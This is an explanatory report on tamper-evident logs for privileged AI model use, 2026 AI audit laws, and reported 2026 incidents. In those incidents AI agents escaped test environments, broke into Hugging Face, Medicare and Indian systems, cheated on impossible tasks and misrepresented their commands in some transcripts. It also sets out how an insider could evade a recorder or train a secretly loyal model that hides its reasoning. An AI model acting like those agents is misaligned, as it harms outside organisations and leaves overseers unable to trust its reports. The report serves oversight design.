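The mechanism that prevents Apple's servers from keeping requests could also be used to make servers keep them. On the evening of 9 March, the executive's signed request would go to a server that had received the key by proving it was running the recorder software. The recorder would run the gate's checks on the log entry and the auditors' signatures, then load the model, start the agents, and count and record them until they finished.

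Bicakci proposes that the server could sign records of what it ran. In the proposal's example, a public agency uses an AI model to help score grant applications but wants to keep its scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. For each application, the protected part of the server signs a timestamped record that links hashes of the application, the model and criteria used, and the resulting scores. An appeals board can then check that the agency used the declared model and that nobody changed the scores. Bicakci notes that this doesn't show that the scores were fair.

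A similar record of the executive's session could link the number of agents to hashes of the signed request, the model files and the transcript. The recorder would sign it before any employee could access the transcript, so a user could no longer edit a conversation before the company hashes it. The record would also show which model the server actually loaded.

Bicakci keeps the audit log outside the protected part of the server, where an operator can't alter a signed record but might lose it. For privileged access, the recorder could hold back the agents' results until the auditors had signed a log that included the record. Agents that act on outside computers while they run would need this check every few minutes. If the auditors' signatures stopped, the recorder would stop the agents.

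The model files need their own log, because the recorder has to know which files are acceptable. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for openly published models. Publishers would sign each model and put the signing record in Sigstore's log, so that people who download the model can confirm that they have the same version as everyone else. Each publisher would have to watch the log for signatures it never made, as with other software recorded there. Adoption may be slow, because fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, used an earlier signing option.

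An AI company could log hashes of its unreleased models without publishing the files. Outsiders would then see that a new internal model existed and when, and the company could mark which versions lacked safeguards. A hash would not reveal whether somebody had trained a secret loyalty into the model.

### Where the design would strain

Public logging suits PCC because Apple runs a limited number of releases. Mortensen notes that PCC doesn't offer custom models or further training. An AI company's researchers, by contrast, may change their programs many times a day. Logging every change publicly would greatly slow research if each one had to wait for a reviewer, and would otherwise fill the log with builds that nobody read.

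The company could instead keep the recorder small and run it underneath the researchers' programs, where it would start each job, count the processors and hash the inputs and outputs. Reviewers would have one short program to read, and it would seldom change. But the recorder would capture much less about a job than about a conversation. It could show that an engineer ran a certain training program on 9,000 processors for three days, but an auditor would have to study that program to learn what it trained the model to do.

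The people who hold the pieces of the key would decide which releases of the recorder to accept. If the executive ordered a new release that skipped his own sessions, Apple's rules would let it run as soon as its measurement was in the log, and researchers might not see the code for three months. Key holders could insist on reading each release before accepting it, though this would delay repairs when the recorder had a bug. The list of auditors whose signatures the recorder accepts would also have to be part of the measured software. If it were only a setting, the executive could have somebody change it without changing the measurement.

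Under those rules, he could no longer hide a session by giving an order to one administrator. He would have to submit the altered software to the people who check for alterations, and its measurement would remain in the log.

He might still avoid the recorder if an unencrypted copy of the model existed. The staff who trained the model may have one, and so would anyone who copied it before the company introduced the system. To prevent this, the company would need to train the model on recorder-controlled servers from the start and store every saved version encrypted.

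The servers would also be in the company's own buildings. Apple considers physical attack a serious threat. It inspects its servers, fits them with tamper switches and spreads requests across machines, so that opening one yields little. But an AI company's executive could give a trusted engineer weeks alone with a single server that had already received the key. If the engineer extracted the key, the executive could decrypt the model files and run them without a recorder on any computers he could get.

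## The audit rules of 2026 and who could refuse unlogged model use

An executive who runs a copied model without a recorder gets the same answers as he would with one. On the web, an unlogged certificate is useless to an impostor because the victim's browser rejects it. But model output, such as a list of weaknesses in an election authority's computers, is useful to whoever holds it without anyone else having to accept it.

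Whoever refuses unlogged use therefore has to do so before the model answers, and has to control something the session needs, such as the processors, the key to the model files or the company's permission to operate. In December 2026, the main laws and agreements on frontier AI gave nobody that job, though they did require risk reports, audits or logs, some of which covered a company's internal use of its own models.

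### What the rules require

| Rule | What it covers inside the company | Who sees the records | If records are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | logs for listed high-risk uses (not yet in force); purely internal use of a general model is mostly exempt | the companies, and authorities that ask | fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | summaries of risk assessments | state officials | a civil penalty, if the attorney general sues |
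| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | summaries of risk assessments | an office in the Department of Financial Services | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | summaries of risk assessments; a yearly audit | the auditor, two state bodies, and the public in redacted form | as in New York |
| White House Accord | controls on how models behave | the company's own team, its auditor and a board committee | no legal penalty |
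| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | whatever the company opens to them | the evaluators | whatever the contract provides |

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these that explicitly requires logs. Systems used for purposes it lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, must record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep the records for at least six months. An executive's request to a general model for software weaknesses, or for a plan to win over a legislature, would probably fall outside the list.

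Under another part of the Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, order a company to withdraw one from the European market, and impose fines. These powers do little about a model that the company has never put on the market. A recital also exempts a company's own model while the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights.

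Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, examined more than 20 enacted and proposed texts in the US and the EU and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public release. Lawyers could try to use that broader reading, but the newest state laws rule it out. New York and Illinois both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and add separate duties for internal use.

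Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to assign someone to check that their risk controls work, and to report the results to the board. Each company decides who does the checking, according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They also found that outside auditors and evaluators still largely could not examine the risks from using a model internally before its release.

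### Three state laws and one audit

DLA Piper (2026) considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois very similar, apart from the audits that only Illinois requires. Their strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the framework must explain how the company protects unreleased models from tampering by insiders and manages risks from internal use. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Both states exempt these summaries from their freedom-of-information laws.

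None of this requires a record of who used a model. The definition of catastrophic risk would also let a company leave the executive's evening out of its summaries. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". An executive who directs the agents himself provides that oversight, and stealing an election might injure nobody. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that all three laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". A president's staff could use that exclusion to argue for keeping their own sessions out of any report.

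Illinois adopted its law in July 2026. It is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, and reports on whether the company has complied and how good its internal controls are. The company publishes a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and the state also gets the redacted version.

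The auditor checks the company's conduct against the company's own framework, so it can't fault the company for lacking a log that the framework never promised. If a company did promise to put every privileged session in a public log, an unlogged session would violate its framework, the auditor would have to report a material lapse, and the attorney general could sue. The company could later drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This use of the act is inferred from its text, and no company is known to have made such a promise.

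Restrictions on auditors could also weaken a log. The company may forbid an auditor to copy or remove materials, or even restrict its note-taking. The auditor might then not be allowed to leave with a tree head, which reveals nothing about the sessions but is useful only if somebody outside the company keeps it. A state that wanted auditors to protect a log would have to exempt tree heads from these restrictions.

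The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer just above the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Only each state's attorney general can enforce the New York and Illinois laws, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees in California can sue over retaliation. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

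New York and Illinois have one rule that resembles a browser's refusal. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, so ignoring the rule for a year would cost a company $365,000. No machine checks for the statement before a model runs. Still, the legislatures have already made permission to operate depend on a filing, and they could add a log to what a company must file. New York might not need a new law, because the act lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", though it is untested whether that covers a log of model use.

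Congress may limit what states can add. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reported in November 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal AI framework. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state rules stand. A state requirement for a public log would fall within the disputed areas.

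### The Accord and the evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

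*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the four commitments at length. They concern what the models do. Companies are to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" and make sure the models don't break into other systems. If the executive ordered his agents to break in, their user would have intended the access, and the Accord's wording covers unintended access. An auditor might still notice the session while checking the monitoring.

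Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

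Anthropic and OpenAI separately promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could cover internal use more directly than any of the laws, since OpenAI's agreement with its four evaluators includes access to monitoring systems. But an evaluator who found records missing might be able to tell only the company, which is why the October dispute over what evaluators may publish matters.

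### Who could play the browser's part

Chrome can refuse a certificate effectively because it checks every one automatically, does not depend on the issuing CA for income, serves most of the web's users, and leaves the site owner free to get a replacement. No source proposes a party that would refuse unlogged AI sessions in the same way, so the comparison below is an inference.

| Possible refuser | Checks each session? | Independent of the company? | Covers nearly all use? | Can honest users carry on? |
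|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of the model's key | yes | yes, if the company can't replace them | yes, if no other copy exists | yes, by logging |
| Cloud providers | possibly, for large jobs | seldom | no, some developers own data centres | yes, by logging |
| Large customers | no | mostly | no | yes, with a rival's model |
| Government buyers | no | from the company, yes | no | sometimes |
| Auditors | only if a gate needs their signature | they are paid by it | yes | yes, with a signed log |
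| Regulators and courts | no | yes | within their territory | depends on the order |

*The holders of the decryption key* come closest to being able to refuse unlogged use. If the model's files stay encrypted until a server attests that it runs the recorder, software checks every time, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. Refusing one session also does less harm than cutting off a whole company, because an honest engineer can log the session and carry on, and only a user who wants no entry is blocked.

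Making the key holders independent is harder. Somebody has to choose them, and the arrangement achieves little if the company can dismiss them. The check also relies on the processor maker to vouch for each chip. Nvidia, the largest maker, earns its money from AI companies and signed the Accord alongside them. It would have little commercial reason to build a feature its biggest customers did not want.

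*A cloud provider* owns the machines, so it could refuse to start any job above a certain size without proof that the job is in the log. Splitting the work into smaller jobs would not help the executive much, because the provider can add up all the jobs billed to his company. But he could hide the agents inside a training run that is already logged, because the provider sees how many processors are busy but not what they are doing. Providers also have reasons not to enforce the rule. They compete for AI companies' business, some have invested in those companies, and Google sells computing while building frontier models of its own. If one provider demanded proof and another did not, the company could switch to the one that did not.

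Electricity could serve the same purpose more crudely. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might be more transparent about their internal systems in exchange for access to energy and better security from the government. A power supplier can't tell one session from another, but the government could make a company's supply depend on whether it keeps a log that auditors can check.

Large customers could drop a company whose log had gaps, as Google dropped Symantec. But a bank that uses the public model has little reason to do so, because its own service still works and any harm from a secret session falls on someone else. Browser makers had a reason to act because they were protecting their own users.

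*Government buyers* have more leverage and could demand a log in their contracts. Forethought recommends that governments use procurement terms to impose its safeguards and that they buy military AI from several providers, which would make it easier to drop one. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, proposes a step in this direction with a "procurement gate". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the gate and the blueprint's other main requirements for depending on prerequisites that OpenAI does not state.

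A procurement rule also fails if the head of government is the plotter, or wants the model enough to waive the terms. State governments are a partial safeguard because they answer to other people. The FRONTIER Act would leave their purchasing rules alone, so a state could refuse to buy from a company without a log even if Congress stopped it from requiring one by law.

*Auditors* can withhold a signature, but this stops a session only if a server requires the signature. Under the Illinois act, they write a report once a year. They are more useful for checking whether a party that can refuse unlogged use is actually doing so. Gomez and colleagues describe audits of the systems around a model, which can reveal whether logging captures the interactions it should. They consider these audits less costly and longer-lasting than tests of the model itself, because logging and access controls change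 more slowly than models do.

*Regulators and courts* are the most independent of the company and the slowest. A regulator has to find out about a session before it can object, and a judge needs somebody to bring a case. In American federal cases, a judge who finds that a party destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side may let the jury presume that the records were damaging to that party. This helps only if the party had a duty to keep the records when they disappeared, and no such duty exists for most model sessions today.

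A regulator could do more by requiring others to refuse unlogged use. If the law required every cloud provider to demand a log entry for large jobs, none could win business by dropping the check. Requiring developers to place their models' keys with outsiders would give the chip maker customers for the feature.

### Whether penalties afterwards are enough

Much of the law works without anyone in a position to block a violation. A bank's treasurer can falsify the accounts, and the usual remedy is an audit, prosecution and prison. Penalties don't slow research or let an outage stop urgent work. They also avoid giving anyone the power to cripple a company by refusing to run its most powerful model. A president who controlled that decision might use it against a company that opposed him.

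Existing law may also reach further than the AI statutes suggest. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's court, without waiting for federal AI rules (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Hacking an election authority is already a crime, and a good log would make convictions easier.

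The strongest argument for penalties is that a plot takes time, so a penalty is useful as long as it comes before the last step. An executive who collects weaknesses in March has to wait for an election in November, and prosecutors who learn of the plot in June can arrest him in July.

The Illinois timetable would be too slow for this. If the auditor delivered its report every January, the session of 9 March would come to light ten months later at the earliest, and the public might wait another 30 days. Quarterly summaries arrive sooner, but they would omit the session if the company did not count it as a catastrophic risk. A public log with daily checks would be fast enough if the executive could not keep the session out of it.

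If the plot succeeds, he may never face a penalty, because he will choose the prosecutors. Suppose the plot succeeds with probability *s*, and the authorities catch a failed plotter with probability *c*. He would gain *G* from success and lose *L* if punished. If he weighs these as a gambler would, the threat deters him only when his expected loss is greater than his expected gain:

```
(1 − s) × c × L  >  s × G
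so L must exceed G × s / ((1 − s) × c)
```

With an even chance of catching a failed plotter, the penalty has to be this large:

| Chance that the plot succeeds | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 × the gain |
| 10% | 0.22 × the gain |
| 50% | 2 × the gain |
| 90% | 18 × the gain |

Catching every failed plotter would halve these figures, but deterring someone with a 90% chance of success would still take a penalty nine times as bad as ruling a country is good. No court can impose that, and the fines in New York and Illinois fall on the company rather than the plotter. The calculation is crude, since few people weigh prison against power this way, but it shows that penalties deter least when a model makes the plotter likely to succeed, which is the case that worries Forethought.

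Prosecutors have asked for more than penalties. Kwame Raoul, the attorney general who would enforce the Illinois act, joined 25 other attorneys general in September in calling on Congress to regulate AI before its development causes irreversible damage. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists federal oversight of safety testing among their demands. They were reacting to AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems, not to the danger of a coup, but punishment cannot undo irreversible harm in either case.

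A plotter could also target the people who can refuse, but Forethought argues that no leader could remove certain safeguards alone, such as terms of service enforced by technical means. A set of key holders would be such a safeguard only if the plotter could not replace or coerce enough of them. Holders in several countries would be the hardest to reach, since a new ruler could dismiss a domestic prosecutor but not a foreign key holder. The US government would probably object to letting foreigners decide when an American company may run its most powerful model, even if no one in the government was planning a coup.

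## The agent intrusions of 2026 and how long discovery takes

When nobody can refuse a session beforehand, a log helps only if someone reads it and responds in time. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their own agents had got into other organisations' computers during training or testing, and the published dates show how long discovery took. By the companies' accounts, the agents went beyond their tasks without anyone directing them to, so the dates show how fast companies read their own records when no insider is trying to hide the evidence.

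### From the first alert to the public disclosure

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in a closed environment, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's own technical report traces the events back to the spring:

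| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | agents reached the internet from a closed environment | around this time, one team noticed such access and the messages |
| 27 June | a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the network | traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | an internal server failed under the agents' traffic | found that agents had taken control of it, and rebuilt it |
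| 7 July | cyber tests resumed | |
| 11–13 July | agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by unknown agents | asked Hugging Face whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | a new alert at 12:03 UTC | began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | told the public |

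OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. It had received the first alert two weeks before the break-in. The staff who investigated correctly identified the test from the records and saw that agents were using the server to pass messages, but they did not recognise that this was dangerous. OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the messages even after the server failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

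Hugging Face, the victim, was quicker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its detection system, which uses AI to sort security data, had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Staff then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, work they said would usually take days. They had to run a model on their own computers because commercial AI services blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

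Hugging Face therefore had a detailed record of the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out, while OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know they had attacked anyone. They made the connection only when OpenAI reported the credentials it had found and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

A public log might have helped here, although this is an inference and none of these sources discusses one. If AI companies had been required to publish an entry whenever they ran thousands of agents on hacking tests with safeguards off, Hugging Face could have looked up on 16 July who had been running such tests that weekend and asked them. The entries would not have needed to mention Hugging Face. The log could have saved up to four days, but it would not have prevented the intrusion.

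METR's investigation shows how much reading such an incident requires. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". The investigators first took a recurring word in the messages for the name of a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name one agent had given itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

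Some of the records also contained false passages. METR found that agents had misrepresented their commands in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, so the two statements may concern different records. A transparency log would have preserved the false passages along with the true ones.

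### Intrusions that the victims missed

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August, during a review of its training records prompted by the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses official documents to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had logged the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly listed address. Officials saw the email the next day and confirmed the breach on 14 September. The prime minister announced it on 23 September.

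*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it should have told Australia sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of contact with its agents. It was searching about 50 petabytes of records, going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The agents had also contacted US government websites, and *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (SecurityWeek, 2026) described the review as still under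 way in late September.

On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI companies' agents had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations and read personal and confidential data. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of the organisations had detected the access. Agents in separate operations had also found and reused the same exposed credential, so a warning after the first operation might have stopped the others. An unnamed official said in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* that the damage was limited because the AI companies had found the access in time and reported it.

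Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports that these organisations had not noticed either.

| Case | First access | Company knew | Public knew | First access to public | Who noticed first |
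|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days | the victim |
| Australian Medicare | 18 June | by 12 August | 23 September | 97 days | OpenAI |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | from April | by 30 July | 30 July | three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Indian organisations | unknown | unknown | 15 October | unknown | the AI companies |

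The table leaves out incidents that nobody has found or disclosed, and there may be many. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the security of its tests. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), citing NBC News, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) gives the same total and adds that the company allegedly missed warnings before the July attack. According to Inc. Russia (2026), OpenAI replied that it had investigated the attack in detail, published its findings and strengthened its monitoring, and that the suit singles out one company for a problem all large developers share. No court has ruled on the allegations.

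### Where the time goes

Five things have to happen before anyone responds to an entry:

```
total delay = time to write the entry
            + time to publish it
            + time until someone reads it
            + time until someone recognises it as bad
            + time until someone acts
```

In the Medicare case, the breach appeared in OpenAI's internal log after 55 days. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, and the public learned of it 13 days after that. Writing the original records took almost none of those 97 days. The dates don't show how much of the first 55 days OpenAI spent reading the records and how much it spent recognising the breach, but it began its review only after a different intrusion had become public.

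A transparency log would shorten some of these steps much more than others. Applying it to the two cases is again an inference:

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare | Effect of a transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | as the agents acted | as the agents acted | small, though a gate could require an entry before the start |
| Publish | 21 July at the earliest | 23 September | large; it would take seconds, or a day with a 24-hour merge delay |
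| Read | first alert on 27 June | August | moderate; outsiders could read the public part |
| Recognise | 20 July | by 12 August | small |
| Act | under six hours to start stopping the tests | 29 days to tell Australia | indirect; outsiders could see how long the company waited |

A log changes the *publishing* step most. If a company had to add a numbered entry to a public log whenever it opened an internal investigation, with a hash in place of the details, outsiders would know without a lawsuit that it had opened 80 investigations and explained 27. The company could still avoid an entry by not opening an investigation or by calling it something else.

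Logs are read sooner only if someone wants to read them. The unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in public logs for eighteen months before anyone reported them. For model access, the useful material would be in private transcripts, which only the company and its auditors could open. The auditors' access may also be limited. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo Research, one of the four outside groups working with OpenAI, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance. A group limited to July's training runs would not have found a breach from June.

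A log does little to help people recognise an intrusion, the step that failed on 27 June. OpenAI now has AI monitors that examine models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor raises a concern. For the most serious alerts, the staff who are paged are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim comes from testing the monitor on an attack the company had already studied, and METR's investigation did not cover the claim.

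These monitors look for models that deceive, cheat or get around security, so they would be less useful against a person misusing a model. If an executive asks for a plan to win over generals, a model that drafts one is doing what its user asked. The staff who get paged also work for the company, and the executive could order them to stand down.

One case from 2026 involves a human suspect. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that, according to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for employees to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. These are allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to NDTV. If they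 are true, a log of the tool's use would have recorded his questions. But a colleague arranging the same trip could have asked the same questions, so someone reading the log would probably have overlooked them until the device was found.

OpenAI took only hours to act when its own servers were in danger, but 29 days to warn somebody else. A rule could shorten the second delay, for example by requiring an automatic private alert to the organisation whose system the agents had entered. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

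### Hours to take power

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup is mainly a problem of coordination. Few officers want to fight one another, and most want to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. They often start with the broadcasting station. Singh based this on interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

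If the outcome depends on what officers expect, it can be settled very quickly. In Turkey, soldiers seized the state broadcaster on the evening of 15 July 2016 and had a presenter read their statement. The president appeared on another channel by video call and urged people into the streets, and the attempt had largely collapsed by morning. South Korea's president declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Parliament voted against it about two and a half hours later, and he withdrew it after about six hours.

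OpenAI took nine days to tell Hugging Face and 84 days to tell Australia. With either delay, a log entry made on the night of a coup would be useful only to prosecutors, and only if the coup had left any in place. Even an entry read within a day would usually be too late.

AI could further shorten the decisive phase of a coup, because a plotter whose soldiers and officials were AI systems would not have to spend the first hours persuading officers that he had won. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked fast. OpenAI writes that they went from running code on one small part of the company's systems to administrator-level access across several of its computer clusters in under 13 hours.

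### Months of preparation

Coup plots usually start long before the coup. South Korean prosecutors alleged that the president had discussed martial law with senior military figures since at least March 2024, about nine months before he declared it. Some of Forethought's scenarios would take even longer, because a secret loyalty would have to pass through one or more generations of models before an army tested, bought and installed the final model. Each training run along the way would use many processors for days or weeks and should appear in a complete log.

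Like a penalty, a warning is useful as long as it arrives before the last step that others could still reverse. The times in the second column are made up for illustration, and the last two columns use the delays before OpenAI told its victims:

| Plan | First entry to last reversible step | 1-day delay | 9-day delay | 84-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an election authority's computers the same night | 13 hours | too late | too late | too late |
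| Collect weaknesses now and use them next month | 30 days | in time | in time | too late |
| Train a secretly loyal model and wait for the army to adopt it | 1 year | in time | in time | in time |

A log is most useful against the slowest plans, and many plans are slow because they require preparation. Even an 84-day delay would leave nine months to find a secretly loyal model before the army relied on it.

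This assumes that somebody recognises the early entry, and OpenAI's experience is discouraging. After the attack, it reviewed millions of records from past training and tests. It found that during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents had increasingly probed their environment for unintended tools, and the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI already had these records but examined them closely only once it knew from the attack what to look for. The agents had also stated their intentions openly in their written reasoning. A plotter could train a loyal model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning, and would try to avoid any incident that gave reviewers a reason to search.

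Old records can help investigators once they have evidence of a plot. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because another incident prompted it to review its records from June. Investigators who found one suspicious training run could likewise search earlier entries for the same user or the same kind of change, and a transparency log would let them check that nobody had removed or altered those entries.

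The executive's best response would be to leave as few early entries as possible. He could prepare with an ordinary public model, in conversations that look harmless, and use privileged access only on the last night. This would limit his preparation, since the public model would refuse some of his requests and he could not alter its training. But preparation may also take less time as models improve. CERT-In found that criminals who used AI agents against Indian companies had cut the time before their attacks took effect from a few days to a few hours. If months of plotting shrank in the same way, the gap between the first entry and the last reversible step would close, and even a log read daily would give little warning.

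## Let's Encrypt's new logs and the volume of AI use

People who check a log daily can rely on it for warnings only if they can read each day's entries within a day. This has become hard with the logs of web certificates. Let's Encrypt, the non-profit CA that issues most of the web's certificates, also runs CT logs. In 2025 it decided to close the ones built to the original RFC 6962 design because they had become too expensive to run and too slow to read.

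### Why the old logs closed

Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in one day than existed in total in 2013. Its old logs, called Oak, kept their entries in databases. To keep the databases manageable, Let's Encrypt split the log into shards, separate logs that each covered a year and later half a year, but a shard still grew to between 7 and 10 terabytes. One test log failed when its database hit a limit of 16 tebibytes. The cloud bill was approaching a million dollars a year.

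Monitors added to the load. Several times, clients trying to read a whole log overloaded the database. Let's Encrypt could limit how fast they read, but then they took longer to find false certificates. Heavy readers could also interfere with CAs, because both used the same database. Christofferson (2025) reported in *Oak 2026h2 Availability* that one shard had been available for new certificates only 98.5% of the time over 30 days. A few clients had been sending requests without pausing. Let's Encrypt slowed them down and paid for faster databases.

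Aas also blamed the merge delay. Several important logs had failed to add certificates within the promised 24 hours, and browsers can stop trusting a log that misses this deadline.

In August 2025 Let's Encrypt rescheduled the closing of its Oak logs to new entries for 30 November, so that browsers would trust the replacement logs first. On 11 December McPherrin (2025) confirmed in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only* that Oak had closed to new entries. The last shards were due to go offline at the end of February 2026.

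### A log made of ordinary files

With the old interface, one monitor might request entries 1,000 to 1,300 and another entries 1,007 to 1,290. The operator's servers have to search the database and compress the result for each request, and can rarely reuse a response.

The replacement, which Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, stores the log as files of 256 entries each. Entry 5,000,000, for example, is always in file 19,531, counting from zero. A full file never changes, so any cheap web server can store a copy and send it to every reader. The hashes of the Merkle tree are also stored in files of 256, and readers use them to build their own proofs. For a log of a billion entries, a reader would fetch four files of at most 8 kilobytes each to build a proof of 960 bytes.

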